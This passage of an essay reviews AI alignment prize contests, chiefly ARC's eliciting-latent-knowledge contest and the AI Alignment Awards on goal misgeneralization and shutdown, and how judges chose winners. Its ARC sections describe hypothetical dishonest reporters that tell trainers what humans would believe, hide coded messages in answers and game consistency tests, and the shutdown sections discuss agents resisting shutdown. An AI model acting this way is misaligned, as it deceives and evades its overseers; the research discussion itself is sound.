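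ARC believed that a reporter essentially always has such ways to hide a message, so it did not think it learned anything by pointing them out. An entry that failed in this way received $1,000.

Better entries included defenses. Some removed the wording altogether or allowed only a few possible answers. Others required the answers to be consistent with each other, so that the reporter could not make up each one separately.

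The reporter can defeat these only by inventing an entire world that fits the video and hiding its message in the choice of world. Its answers then agree because they all describe that world. In ARC's simplest example, the reporter invents details about the far side of the moon, which don't contradict its answers about the vault. An entrant can prevent this by asking only relevant questions. But when a thief might have tampered with the camera, the video also leaves much of the room uncertain, including whether the thief did so. The reporter could use its answer to that question as part of the message.

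ARC did not know whether a reporter could do this with a practical amount of computation. It awarded these entries prizes because it had to assume that one could, which it called a "substantive additional pessimistic assumption."

The difference between $1,000 and at least $5,000 depended on whether the judges thought they had assumed anything new. It is reasonable to pay more for a proposal that forces the breaker to assume a stranger world. Entrants had less reason to expect that some assumptions would not count as new, because hidden messages were not among the nine listed features. But the Alignment Research Center had warned them in general terms that the breaker would often imagine a model that chooses its output purely to score well in training, so an entrant who took that warning seriously could have foreseen the problem.

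The published explanation did not satisfy every entrant. One wrote that his proposal hardly differed from this family and asked where he had gone wrong. His proposal passed messages from one reporter to the next in a random series, to make it harder for the reporters to agree on a code. He suspected that they might still hide codes in ordinary language, a flaw that under ARC's standard would limit the proposal to a mention at most. By contrast, a winner of $10,000 thought that his entry survived the counterexamples in ARC's post, possibly including the harder one, although he was not sure that his method was promising in practice.

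### Requiring continuity

Marks, who won the $20,000, is the only person listed for the proposal that a reporter's answers should change smoothly. Suppose a robber raises a screen in front of the camera to show a fake picture of the diamond. This takes one second on the first attempt, and each later attempt takes half as long as the one before. By the tenth attempt, the screen goes up in about two thousandths of a second, between two frames of the video, so nobody watching can see it happen.

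Very little has changed in the room since the ninth attempt, so the direct translator gives nearly the same answers. The human simulator has reported a theft nine times but now reports that the diamond is safe. Training could find pairs of situations in which the predictor's internal states, z₁ and z₂, are very close, and penalize a reporter whose answers for the two are far apart.

Two similar internal states can describe different worlds. ARC imagined a predictor that stores its knowledge as sentences. Adding "not" to a sentence barely changes the text but reverses its meaning, so an honest translation would change abruptly and the human simulator might look smoother.

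ARC doubted that there is always a smoother representation the predictor could be asked to use instead. Even in ordinary physics, a slight change in a ball's momentum can lead to an abrupt change in its position a few seconds later. ARC had found no definition of continuity that reliably favored honesty. None of the nine listed features included a predictor with this sort of internal language, so the breaker had needed something new.

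### An ambiguous verdict

The proposals that limit the reporter's access to information were harder to classify. An honest reporter needs the predictor's information about what is happening in the room, while a human simulator needs information about what the video shows. A reporter that can read only a few of the predictor's activations may have enough information to answer honestly but not enough to imitate a person.

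Some entrants let the reporter select which parts of the predictor's state to read and penalized it for reading too much. This fails when a small part of the state is enough to show what people will believe but not what is true. ARC's list already contained a very similar counterexample, about reporters that read the late stages of the predictor's computation. In that counterexample, a model could compute what people would believe at an earlier stage than the truth, rather than from fewer activations.

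The judges wrote that these two counterexamples were technically different but had an identical structure, which made it "a little bit ambiguous" whether the proposals deserved a prize. They rarely had to decide, because most entries contained other ingredients that took a more complicated counterexample to break. But their rule required them to distinguish a new counterexample from an old one in a different setting, and they never said how to do this.

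Other versions avoided this problem but had a different one. An entrant could fix in advance which activations the reporter sees for each question. ARC imagined a predictor that lists facts in the order it infers them, so nobody can know beforehand where in the list the diamond will appear. Training could instead show different reporters random parts of the state, in the hope that some would see enough to translate but not enough to simulate. But if simulation needs far fewer activations than translation, almost any selection that allows translation will also allow simulation.

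### Prizes for doubtful counterexamples

Several prizes went to proposals that ARC could break only by making assumptions it was unsure about. One proposal was to compress the predictor's state before it reaches the reporter, keeping enough to answer questions but removing the details of the video. ARC replied that the compressor could simulate a person and store only what that person would believe. This would take less space because it discards everything the person would not find meaningful, but the reporter would then repeat the person's mistakes.

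ARC admitted that it wasn't clear whether anyone could compute such a compression. The most obvious method goes through every possible world. In practice, ARC expected the best compressor to use something like honest translation in some places and imitation in others. This is an odd counterexample, but the contest was about what could happen, and ARC awarded a prize for the additional assumption.

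Another proposal would test the reporter with hypothetical questions. Suppose the reporter answers that the diamond is in the room. The trainers look for the smallest change to the predictor's state that makes the reporter answer that the diamond is gone, rerun the rest of the prediction, and ask people whether the reporter's other answers now make sense. An honest reporter should pass because the change alters the predictor's representation of the room.

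A dishonest reporter can check one fixed part of the predictor's state for changes. If that part looks normal, the reporter simulates a person. If someone has changed it, the reporter reads the change as a code describing a hypothetical situation and answers as a person would in that situation. Writing a short code changes the predictor's state less than actually removing the diamond from the predictor's picture of the world, so the trainers' search for the smallest change finds the code, and the answers look perfectly consistent.

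Other entries trained a series of reporters, each for a slightly more capable predictor. The earliest predictor might be so simple that honesty is the easiest way to answer. After that, a small update should keep the reporter honest, while switching to a human simulator would take a larger one. ARC noted that many machine learning researchers similarly hope that systems that are honest early in training will stay honest.

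The hope fails if a predictor develops a new way of modeling the world. ARC illustrated this with the Game of Life, a simulation in which cells on a grid switch on and off by simple rules. A predictor can track every cell, or it can track "gliders", patterns that travel across the grid. Even if it introduced the second method gradually, giving it only a little weight in its forecasts at first, the honest reporter would need a complete new dictionary as soon as the method appeared. If that dictionary is more complicated than a model of a person, training will add a human simulator for the new method.

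ARC had already published its objections to some proposals. Its report covered AI assistants that help people label the data, and an earlier post covered some ways of adding or hardening sensors. Another idea was to reward answers that help people forecast the rest of the video. But a human simulator can look at what the video will show and then describe a world that would lead a person to expect it. This false description could help people forecast the video better than the truth would.

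One entrant asked whether people could instead train many reporters and find the honest one afterwards. He suggested testing them on unusual inputs and looking for a small group that behaved differently, since honest reporters should be rare. A judge pointed out that a human simulator can be modified in exponentially many ways, and each modification could form its own group, larger than the honest one. The entrant accepted this and concluded that his approach was a dead end.

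### What the judges admitted

The Alignment Research Center acknowledged many fuzzy judgment calls, slightly inconsistent standards between the two halves of the contest, and "no doubt" plenty of mistakes. It apologized but said it did not have time to correct them. It also warned that failing to win a prize did not consistently mean an idea lacked value, since many interesting entries had not met the condition about counterexamples.

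ARC did not say whether it had become stricter or more lenient. If the seven awards from the first round are among the 32 prizes, the judges gave one prize for about every four early proposals and one for about every seven later ones. The average prize fell from $10,000 to $7,200. These changes would fit a stricter standard, but the later entries could equally have been weaker. The comparison is rough because ARC sometimes gave one award for several proposals.

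ARC's admissions are more useful than the silence that usually follows a contest, but an entrant who narrowly missed a prize could not use them to tell whether ARC had judged that entry inconsistently. Nobody outside ARC could check either, because ARC did not publish most of the proposals, although it encouraged entrants to publish their own.

### The appeal by P

One mistake came to light. An anonymous entrant, "P," won $10,000 in the first round and submitted at least five proposals. In the forum discussion of the Alignment Research Center's results, P argued that no known counterexample defeated the fifth proposal, which had received an honorable mention.

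P's idea was to run the reporter in reverse. An ordinary reporter takes the predictor's state and a question and produces an answer. P's model would take a question and an answer and estimate how probable each state of the predictor was. To get an answer, its owners would try all the possibilities and choose the one with the highest probability according to Bayes' rule:

Pr(A | Q, z) ∝ Pr(A | Q) × Pr(z | Q, A),

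where Q is the question, A is a possible answer and z is the state of the predictor. Suppose the diamond is usually safe, so "yes" has a prior probability of 0.9 and "no" has 0.1. If the actual state is 1,000 times likelier when the diamond is gone, "yes" scores 0.9 and "no" scores 100. P expected differences so large that the prior would hardly matter.

P thought this would favor honesty because an honest model has a simpler task when generating. Given the answer "a diamond," it fills in a diamond. A dishonest model also has to work out which other scenes would make a person say "a diamond," such as a screen in front of the camera. If all the answers in the training data are correct, this extra work brings no benefit, and a penalty on complexity should remove it.

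P assumed that ARC had rejected the proposal because a reporter could randomize its answers. A judge replied that ARC had grouped it with proposals for reporters that help a second AI, and that the problem with those was hidden messages. ARC had not listed P's name under that group because P had won a prize for something else and ARC had been inconsistent about listing people twice.

P answered that hidden messages would not help this model. Training would not reward it for sending information. It would reward it for giving accurate probabilities, using a penalty of −log q(x) when x occurs and the model gave it probability q(x). If p is the true distribution, the average penalty satisfies

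Eₚ[−log q(x)] ≥ Eₚ[−log p(x)],

with equality only when q and p are the same. A model that put a code into its description of the far side of the moon would make its probabilities less accurate and do worse. This was a good answer to the objection ARC had given.

The judge (presumably Christiano, as P called him Paul) looked at the document again and said he had misremembered the proposal. He described the algorithm as he now understood it and explained how it would go wrong. P corrected the description. The judge then asked how the model would represent the probabilities and assumed it would generate the predictor's state one piece at a time.

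P replied that this was probably the worst possible choice, and that the first page of the entry had specified a different model, a conditional variational autoencoder, which generates all the pieces together. The judge then realized that he had been looking at P's second submission throughout the discussion. He had not noticed that the fifth was very similar.

He now agreed that the idea was appealing and, for the time being, more promising than the versions that hidden messages could defeat. He worried that one answer gives a model so little information about the predictor's whole state that the model might not learn to use it, but he was willing to set that concern aside.

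The judge's main objection was a new counterexample. During training the people are always right, so the model learns to assume that nobody has secretly tampered with anything. When it generates a state, it may reach the evidence of tampering before the diamond. Given that evidence, the most likely explanation is that the person made a mistake, so the model stops relying on the answer it was given. A missing diamond then no longer counts against the answer "yes." The judge called this "not yet a formal description" and said he would think about it more.

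P replied that such a model would gain nothing in training, where people never make mistakes, and asked for pseudocode. P later marked that comment as no longer endorsed, without giving a reason. Neither of them mentioned changing the award.

It is therefore uncertain whether the honorable mention was wrong. The judge had based his new counterexample on the listed one about finding out what people will believe before what is true, but he thought it was harder to make work here. The proposal deserved a mention if this was only a variation on the listed counterexample, and a prize if it counted as a separate one. The judges had met the same ambiguity in the proposals limiting what a reporter can see. P may not have lost much money either way, since the rules promised little extra for sending in several good ideas.

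The judge had certainly defended the verdict with reasons that did not apply to the entry. He discovered this because ARC had published its reasons and answered comments, and because P kept replying. Roughly 140 other proposals received no award, and most of the people who submitted them had at best a general explanation for a whole family of proposals. One case is not enough to estimate how often the judges misread an entry, and entrants who did not see their own proposal in the published summaries had little reasoning to dispute.

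## Choosing judges and scoring essays

When ARC rejected a proposal, it could usually name the counterexample that defeated it. AI Alignment Awards, which opened two contests for short essays in late 2022, had no comparable test. Its verdicts depended on a rubric (a written list of weighted criteria) and on the people who applied it.

### Two problems and a search for talent

One contest was about goal misgeneralization, in which an AI system keeps its abilities in unfamiliar situations but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. Suppose designers train an agent to collect a coin that is always at the far right of the level. Going for the coin and running to the right earn the same reward, so the agent may learn either goal. When the coin is somewhere else, the agent may still avoid every obstacle skilfully but run to the far right instead of to the coin. AI Alignment Awards asked for ways to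 prevent, detect or predict such failures, or for new examples. It suggested looking for an agent that is trained to care about only the next ten steps but learns to plan much further ahead.

The other contest was about the shutdown problem. Researchers call a system corrigible if it lets people correct it or turn it off. Anyone who proposed a solution had to explain how it dealt with the difficulties described in a 2015 paper by Nate Soares and colleagues, and how it might fail.

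The organizers wanted to make progress on both problems and to find talented people, and they called newcomers to alignment their main target audience. An earlier post, *Up to $500 for alignment contest ideas*, described the plan as a "talent search contest" and offered money for ways of presenting alignment to bright high school students. The two aims can conflict when judges pick winners, because an essay may show talent without containing an idea worth pursuing.

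### The first rules

Under the first published rules, about ten undergraduate and graduate students would mark every essay without knowing who wrote it. Essays with a score of 85 or more would go to about five senior researchers and directors of alignment organizations, who would also mark them blind. Both groups would use the same formula:

score = 0.25u + 0.5p + 0.25l,

where u is the entrant's understanding of a core problem, p is how well the entrant explains what the proposal contributes, and l is how well the entrant explains its limitations.

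If judges mark each criterion out of 100, an essay with 80 on all three fails. An essay with full marks for understanding and limitations needs at least 70 for its proposal to pass. One with full marks for understanding and its proposal still fails if it gets less than 40 for limitations, so an entrant who never mentions how the idea could go wrong can't pass. That seems right for a subject in which most ideas go wrong. But none of the criteria measures whether the proposal would work. Even p, the largest, measures the entrant's "ability to articulate" how the proposal helps.

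A fixed pass mark is also fair only if ten students mark to the same standard. The senior judges can correct a mark that is too generous in the next round, but they never see an essay that fails because a student marked it too harshly. A student's mark could decide whether an essay earned at least $1,000, because the rules promised that much to every essay that reached the second round, until the total came to $500,000. Open Philanthropy lists its grant for the contest at $75,000, a figure it updated in January 2024.

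A reader called Lawrence compared these rules with the contest website and found that they disagreed.

| | First rules | Website | What the organizers settled on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Up to 1,000 words | Up to 500 words, plus supplementary material | 500 words, often with a request for a longer version |
| Number of entries | One for each problem | Several | No limit |
| Judges | About ten students, then about five senior people | Richard Ngo, Lauro Langosco, Nate Soares and John Wentworth | Four first-round judges, then three senior ones |

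The rules also gave December 1 as the deadline. The organizers said they had posted an old version by mistake and told entrants to trust the website. They corrected the deadline to March 1 and later extended it to May 1, 2023. Students and other junior researchers would now screen the essays only if many arrived.

According to AI Alignment Awards, Thomas Larsen, Lauro Langosco, David Udell and Peter Barnett judged the first round, and Soares, Ngo and Wentworth judged the second. The organizers published no scores with the results, so outsiders cannot tell whether the pass mark of 85 or the weights still applied after the rules changed.

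### What the judges rewarded

The contests drew 118 submissions, and seven won final prizes of $5,000 to $16,000. The organizers had advertised prizes of up to $100,000 but warned that they would pay the larger sums only for exceptional work. They report five honorable mentions in their summary but list six below it.

Elliott Thornley won the $16,000 for an entry on the shutdown problem. Soares and his colleagues had proved theorems suggesting that the problem is hard for agents that maximize expected utility. Thornley proved that it is hard even for agents that satisfy weaker conditions. Roughly, the more useful such an agent is, the more situations in which it will try to cause or prevent the pressing of its shutdown button. A useful agent that does neither must therefore violate at least one of the theorems' conditions, and Thornley examined them to find the most promising one to drop.

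He chose completeness. A complete agent, given any two options, either prefers one or is indifferent between them. If it is indifferent, a slight improvement to either option creates a preference. But an agent can also have what Thornley calls a preferential gap, a lack of preference that persists when one option is slightly improved. For example, someone who cannot choose between two very different careers may still be unable to choose when one of them offers another $100 a year.

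Thornley wanted agents to have such a gap between any two courses of events in which the button is pressed at different times, so that an agent that could achieve slightly more by staying on longer would not prefer to. To train this, he proposed putting the agent in the same environment many times and rewarding it for choosing evenly among the possible courses of events. He also listed weaknesses, including that the agent might lose its gaps as it became more capable.

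Soares praised Thornley for splitting the problem into finer assumptions and arguing coherently about which of them designers could weaken. He would have liked a shorter paper that went deeper into what happens when an agent violates the standard axioms of rational choice.

Soares also commented on Maximilian Snyder's impossibility proof, which won $11,000. Snyder's first condition is that when two actions carry the same chance of shutdown, the agent should prefer the one with the higher expected utility. His second is that the agent should prefer an action that does better than another both if shutdown happens and if it doesn't, regardless of how the actions affect the chance of shutdown. The following figures, which are not Snyder's, show how the conditions conflict.

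| Action | Chance of shutdown | Utility if shut down | Utility if not | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 1 | 11 | 2 |
| B | 10% | 0 | 10 | 9 |
| C | 10% | 11 | 1 | 2 |
| D | 90% | 10 | 0 | 9 |

A is better than B whether or not shutdown happens, so the agent prefers A to B by the second condition. B and C have the same chance of shutdown and B has the higher expected utility, so the agent prefers B to C by the first condition. By the same reasoning, it prefers C to D and D to A, which makes its preferences circular. Soares expected the result to be useful for examining other people's proposals, since anyone who claims a solution has to say which condition it gives up and why.

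The largest prize for goal misgeneralization, also $11,000, went to Thane Ruthenis, who argued that a system in training tends to value things that lead to the goal its designers reward, rather than the goal itself. For example, evolution selected people for spreading their genes, and they came to love their children. Ruthenis added that each value a system learns depends on those it has already learned, so nobody can predict the final result without following the whole process. The entry offered a mathematical framework for the first claim and a sketch of one for the second.

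Wentworth wrote that the proposal "isn't particularly promising, as the author recognizes." He still admired the entry because it showed an unusually strong grasp of a part of the problem that people tend to understand badly.

So the best-paid entry in one of the two contests contained a proposal that the judge did not expect to produce anything useful. A sponsor that wanted to buy solutions could reasonably complain about this, but one looking for researchers would have no reason to, and the first rules did give half of the marks for understanding and candor about limits. Still, an entrant who read only that the prizes were for progress on the two problems could not have guessed how far insight into a problem would make up for a weak proposal.

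Ngo's comments on other winners are similarly mixed. Pedro Afonso Oitavén de Sousa suggested explaining an agent through a series of ever simpler circuits, ending with one small enough to check exhaustively. Ngo found this rough but worth investigating. Elliot Nelson proposed giving an agent a reason to shut down, which is that people would correct its beliefs about its objective before putting it back to work. Ngo pointed out that this would probably require ways to elicit or interpret the latent beliefs of powerful models, which is close to the problem ARC's contest had left unsolved.

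The third was the experimental paper by Ethan Perez and three co-authors. Perez had advised the contest, so the organizers divided the $6,000 among his co-authors, but the paper still took one of the seven prizes. ARC had been stricter when its board member entered and had given him no award, but he had entered alone.

### The dispute over the panel

The website listed Ngo, Langosco, Soares and Wentworth as judges. Soon after the announcement, a commenter called Jan wrote that these names would look very odd to machine learning researchers. By his quick count, the four had one first-author paper at a top machine learning conference between them, and it belonged to Langosco, a PhD student with ten citations. Jan expected the judging to be good, but he worried that outsiders would see a community with hundreds of thousands of dollars to spend and no senior researcher willing to take its ideas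 seriously.

Sam Bowman agreed, and thought the large sums, subjective criteria and small circle of judges would together look "pretty fishy" to established researchers. He expected this to cancel out much of the benefit even if the contest was fair and produced good work. The prize he was helping to run had a larger, more varied panel and also used outside reviewers.

An organizer answered that few researchers had thought substantially about these particular problems, and that AI Alignment Awards had chosen judges who could evaluate them. Langosco was first author of the first paper on goal misgeneralization, and Soares was first author of a foundational paper on corrigibility. The organizer considered the panel reasonably but not extremely well credentialed, and said that several machine learning researchers who saw the plans beforehand had not found it very strange. The organizer added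 that the contest was not mainly for established researchers. Jan was unconvinced. He guessed that more than 60% of the people in his lab would react as he had described, and he thought the problem was easy to fix.

Koen Holtman's objection was more serious because it concerned the verdicts. He associated Soares and Wentworth with the view that only a scientific revolution can solve alignment, a view he said most people in AI safety no longer held. He wondered what would happen to less radical proposals and volunteered to join the panel. He also doubted that a 500-word essay marked by students could count as research, but thought more highly of the contest after the organizer explained that people who wrote promising essays would often be asked for more.

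The organizers had invited suggestions for judges, but the final panel was the original one without Langosco, who moved to the first round. So the three people who chose the winners had no first-author papers by Jan's count, and two of them were the ones whose outlook worried Holtman.

The winners do not support the strongest version of his fear. The panel gave money to an experimental study of existing language models, and its largest prize went to a proposal that developers could try with ordinary reinforcement learning. Without seeing the 100 or so entries that received nothing, it is impossible to tell whether this panel was harder on modest proposals than another would have been.

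There is better evidence that a narrow panel can misjudge how original an idea is. Paul de Font-Reaulx won $5,000 for an entry about the hierarchical structure of human values, in which people value one thing because it leads to another. Wentworth took from it that researchers could represent these relationships in a structured way, much as a Bayes net represents probabilities, and called this "novel-to-me." A reader of the results replied that Yoav Shoham, a computer scientist, had already worked on a similar formalism, and pointed to two papers. Wentworth had claimed only that the idea was new to him, but a judge from the right part of computer science might have known the papers before the prize was awarded.

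The organizers were right that the field had few specialists, and a famous professor who had never thought about shutdown would have been a poor replacement for Soares. But they could have added one or two outsiders without removing anyone. The reputational complaint also mattered more than the organizers acknowledged, because the contest hoped to raise awareness.

### Judges from inside the sponsor

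Open Philanthropy used only its own staff and contractors to judge its 2023 AI Worldviews Contest. Open Philanthropy (2023) presented the contest as a successor to the cancelled Future Fund competition. Each essay had to address one of two questions. The first was how likely it is that someone develops artificial general intelligence (AGI) by January 1, 2043, where AGI is roughly AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. The second was how likely humanity is to suffer an existential catastrophe from losing control of AGI, if AGI arrives by 2070.

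Open Philanthropy told entrants what its panelists believed but kept the panelists' names secret, so that nobody would tailor an essay to one panelist's beliefs. The panelists' probabilities ranged from about 10% to 45% for AGI by 2043, and from about 5% to 50% for catastrophe.

Open Philanthropy's *AI Worldviews Contest Official Rules* set out three stages. First, one or two judges checked, without seeing names, that each essay was a good-faith entry, meaning that it was original, answered the question, engaged critically with the academic literature and was not generated by software. Then one to four judges picked at least 24 finalists, and one to eight judges chose the six winners. The second stage, which the rules allowed a single judge to decide alone, eliminated most of the 135 submissions.

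In the later stages, judges awarded 0 to 10 points on each of two criteria. How far an essay changed a judge's beliefs counted for 67% of the score, and how well it clarified the underlying concepts counted for 33%. According to the rules, longer essays might score lower because judges could find them harder to engage with.

If essays are scored by how much they change judges' beliefs, the scores depend on what each judge already believes and knows, even if all of them reason perfectly. Suppose an essay contains evidence that should halve anyone's odds on AGI by 2043. A judge who began at 45% (odds of 0.82) would end at 29% (odds of 0.41), a change of 16 percentage points. A judge who began at 10% would end at about 5%, a change of 5 points. A third judge, who had heard the argument years earlier, wouldn't move at all. The three should therefore give the essay different scores, and a high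 score reflects the judge's prior views as much as the essay.

This supports Schukraft's remark that another panel might have picked other winners. He added that the judges did not endorse everything in the winning essays, and sometimes liked an entry because it argued clearly for a conclusion they rejected. Five of the six winners wrote about risk and one about timing. The rules allowed this because they did not require the $225,000 to be split between the two questions.

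In the discussion of the results, Schukraft said that even the judges' views had not moved "a ton" in response to the winning entries as a whole. Open Philanthropy still had to pay for them because the contest awarded prizes by rank. Readers asked which arguments had changed whose mind. One of them had published a rebuttal to a first-prize essay that argued from interest rates that markets do not expect transformative AI soon. He still stood by almost every word of his rebuttal and could not tell what the judges had seen in the essay. The judges' comments were not published, so he could not find out whether they had an answer to his rebuttal or had valued something else.

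### The case for outside judges

David Thorstad had asked for a broader panel as soon as Open Philanthropy announced the contest. He considered its views on AI strong and unusual and, citing research on group deliberation, said that discussion among like-minded people tends to produce groupthink and polarization. He wrote that foundations offering prizes to advance scientific understanding ordinarily put one or two of their own people on the panel, fill the other seats with senior researchers, and hide authors' names from reviewers. He thought a contest judged by insiders would mostly confirm what the sponsor already believed.

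The contest's organizer shared the concern about groupthink. He also admitted that the panel might miss an excellent point from someone with a very different worldview because it came in an unfamiliar style. Open Philanthropy considered outside judges but decided against them because it wanted entries to change its own thinking, and an outsider would find it harder to represent its point of view. It was also testing its views in other ways, including a separate project with people who disagreed with it about AI risk.

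Other commenters also made this defense. One argued that if Open Philanthropy appointed a social conservative as a judge, an entrant might win with arguments that appealed to her but didn't persuade Open Philanthropy. Thorstad replied that finding compelling arguments is different from finding arguments that Open Philanthropy considers compelling. Another commenter suggested that Open Philanthropy could commit to acting on the judgment of a more diverse group.

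Open Philanthropy's reasoning holds for a sponsor that can recognize good arguments but hasn't yet come across some of them. If its staff share a blind spot, however, they are most likely to mark down the entries that expose it, so the contest fails where it would have been most valuable. Outside judges who only helped pick the finalists would have reduced this risk with little downside, since Open Philanthropy's staff would still have made the final choice.

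### Essay contests since 2024

In 2024 the research group AI Impacts hosted a contest on the automation of wisdom and philosophy, and its judges published far more of their reasoning. Philosophy here meant trying to find answers by thinking, without being able to observe them. In *Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy*, Cotton-Barratt named five judges and listed four criteria, without weights: whether an entry tackled an important part of the subject, whether its analysis or ideas were good, whether the writing was clear and suitably cautious, and whether the judges would be excited to see others build on it.

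AI Impacts' *Winners of the Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy* reports 90 entries. One of the five judges, Wei Dai, withdrew because of timing. The other four largely agreed on the best four entries but not on their order, so the organizers abandoned the announced prizes of $10,000 and $5,000. Instead, they split $20,000 among those entries according to the judges' average views, awarding $7,000, $6,000, $4,000 and $3,000. They also dropped the separate prizes for four categories, because many entries fitted more than one, and paid ten runners-up $500 each.

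The new amounts reflected the judges' opinions more accurately than a sharp drop from first to second place would have. The organizers said they had tried not to break any commitment that people might have relied on. Rudolf Laine, who came out highest on average, received $3,000 less than the advertised first prize and might disagree that they succeeded.

The judges' comments on the winners include a good deal of criticism. David Manley, a philosopher, advised anyone who read Laine's essays to also read, as a counterbalance, a runner-up's case against making AI wise. Linh Chi Nguyen thought Gabriel Recchia's proposal to build more datasets was promising but not very original, and wanted it to be more novel or more detailed. Bradford Saad, another philosopher, thought sensible, straightforward suggestions like Recchia's deserved more encouragement than attempts at theoretical insight. Nguyen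 and Saad applied the same four criteria to Recchia's essay but disagreed about what the field needed.

Ruthenis won again, taking $6,000, and the judges again had reservations. Nguyen found many interesting ideas but thought the essay often stated them without arguing for them. Saad had already seen a number of the ideas in writing from the Rationalist community, the circle around LessWrong. He said that if he hadn't known that writing, he would have significantly overestimated the entry's originality, as many academic philosophers would. The reverse happened with de Font-Reaulx's entry, where the judge knew the alignment community's ideas and a reader knew the relevant computer science. A panel drawn from several fields is less likely to award a prize for an idea that another field already has.

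The winners received the judges' feedback and could revise their essays before publication. Laine and Chris Leong, who won the $4,000, split their essays into parts. The published comments mostly describe the original versions, so some criticisms no longer apply to the final essays.

A 2026 philosophy contest on cluelessness, the worry that nobody can foresee the long-run effects of their actions, made its largest prize depend on whether the judges changed their minds. According to *Results*, the three judges read 76 essays and awarded a first prize of $2,500 and joint second prizes of $1,500, but withheld the further prize of up to $50,000 because their minds had not changed significantly. Open Philanthropy could not do this in 2023 because its prize schedule was fixed. Withholding the prize keeps a sponsor from paying when the judges aren't persuaded, but it also means the sponsor saves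 money if the judges are hard to persuade.

Sometimes one person has done all the screening. Tremlett said in *Announcing* that he alone would choose which essays the judges saw in a 2025 contest about a book of essays on longtermism, the view that influencing the long-term future is a major moral priority. The judges included Thorstad, who had criticized Open Philanthropy's panel two years earlier. *Essays on Longtermism Competition Winners* records that two essays still had equal scores after three judges had marked them, and that the organizer made them joint second instead of asking for another round. In the comments, an entrant said the prospect of such influential people reading the essay was a strong incentive to write it. Open Philanthropy weakened that incentive in its own contest by keeping its panel anonymous.

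Some corrigibility research has won prizes without being entered in a contest. Harms (2026), in *Corrigibility Prizes for Existing Work*, announced $48,000 for recent research, after $27,000 in July. He chose the winners himself and said that the awards represented only his "single perspective." He deliberately passed over established figures, including Soares and Wentworth, in favor of lesser-known people who were still active in the area. Researchers did not have to spend time on entries that might lose, but Harms could miss work he had not come across, although he invited readers to send him suggestions.

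Two contests that had not reported results by early December 2026 have chosen larger or more academic panels. In *AI Philosophy Competition*, Goodsell and Thornley (2026) invited essays written mainly by AI and named 12 philosophers as judges, including David Chalmers and Hilary Greaves. Thornley, one of the organizers, won the 2023 shutdown prize. Cambridge Digital Minds' *Inter-AI Morality Prize* describes a prize for work on how AI systems treat one another. Three academics will judge entries on originality, usefulness, rigor, clarity and relevance, and may call in other experts for particular entries.

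### Hiding the authors' names

Most of these contests promised some blind grading, which should stop judges from favoring friends and famous names, but this is hard to do in such a small field. Open Philanthropy specified blind grading only for the check on good faith, and it strongly encouraged entrants to post their essays on public forums, where judges could easily come across them with the authors' names attached. Cotton-Barratt promised blind grading for the main prizes only as far as was feasible. He let judges favor people early in their careers for the runner-up prizes, which requires knowing something about the author.

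Recusal rules are also hard to combine with anonymous entries. Saad recused himself from judging one of the runner-up entries in the AI Impacts contest because he had worked with its author on related research, so he must have known or guessed who wrote it. Cambridge Digital Minds asks for anonymous entries but also forbids judges from scoring entries by their current students, recent co-authors and close collaborators. The two rules can work together only if someone who is not judging sees the names and assigns the entries.

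Harms, who also manages the Corrigibility Research Fund, prefers to know who is applying. In *How I'm Evaluating Corrigibility Grant Applications*, he writes that he often learns more from an applicant's identity than from the application, since someone with a record of good alignment work is much less likely to be a fraud. He accepts that this directs money to people who are already known and makes the field more insular. He is also wary of applicants who cite his papers without understanding them, and knows that publishing his views makes it easier to flatter him.

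His reasons apply better to grants than to prizes, since a prize judge can mark the finished work without knowing the author. A talent search falls somewhere between, because 500 good words are stronger evidence of talent from a student new to the problem than from a researcher who has studied it for years. The first AI Alignment Awards rules called for blind judging in a contest meant to discover newcomers, so the judges could not have taken a beginner's inexperience into account.

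## Checking how far judges agree and which way they lean

Open Philanthropy conceded that a different panel might have picked other winners in its 2023 contest. A sponsor can measure how often that would happen by sending some entries to two panels that work separately, then comparing their verdicts. No sponsor of an alignment prize appears to have published the results of such a test. The best available evidence comes from a benchmark built on alignment researchers' opinions and from experiments in other sciences.

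### Two panels, the same entries

If two panels each pick 10 winners from the same 40 essays and have 5 winners in common, they also agree on 25 losers. They therefore reach the same verdict on 30 of the 40 essays, or 75%.

That sounds respectable, but panels that picked winners by lottery would also agree on most essays, because most essays lose. Each panel would choose any given essay a quarter of the time, so the two would agree on 0.25 × 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.75 = 62.5% of them by luck. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, allows for this:

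κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance-corrected agreement is 0 when winners are picked by lottery and 1 when the panels agree perfectly. Here it is (0.75 − 0.625) / 0.375, or about 0.33. Half of each panel's winners would have lost if the other panel had judged them.

Forty essays are also too few for a reliable answer. The margin of error on the 75% is about 13 points either way, so the sponsor could barely rule out that the judging was random. With 160 essays the margin would fall to about 7 points, but none of the four main alignment contests drew more than 197 entries, so a sponsor would have to judge most of its entries twice.

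The invented figures are close to real ones from NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. In 2014 its organizers had two committees independently review 166 submissions. The committees disagreed on 43 of them, or 26%, and each rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. *The NeurIPS 2021 Consistency Experiment* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2021) repeated the test with 882 papers, after submissions had grown more than fivefold. The committees disagreed on 23%, and again about half of the accepted papers would have changed. In both years kappa works out at roughly a third.

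In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021), Cortes and Lawrence followed up on the papers from their 2014 experiment and found that reviewers' scores for accepted papers had no correlation with later citations, while scores for rejected papers had some. They concluded that the process identified poor papers well but not good ones. If contest judges are similar, a sponsor can trust their decision to discard an essay more than their choice between two finalists.

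Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) found even less agreement among grant reviewers. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, 43 reviewers assessed 25 applications to the US National Institutes of Health, with several reviewers on each. Two scores for the same application were no more alike, on average, than two scores for different applications. The reviewers also differed in how they turned a given number of strengths and weaknesses into a score. But the institutes had eventually funded all 25 projects, some after a revision, so the applications were probably closer in quality than a typical batch, more like a contest's finalists than its full set of entries.

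### How far alignment researchers agree

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) provide the closest evidence from alignment. *TASTE*, their benchmark, tests whether AI models can predict which of two safety proposals an experienced researcher prefers. To build it, they first had to find out whether researchers agreed with each other.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote three short proposals for each of 45 research questions, and ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience judged them. Four of the researchers independently read each set of three, gave every proposal an overall score from 1 to 5, and rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong. They then split into two pairs, and the members of each pair discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. The pairs didn't talk to each other, so each pair's opinions could serve as a check on the other's.

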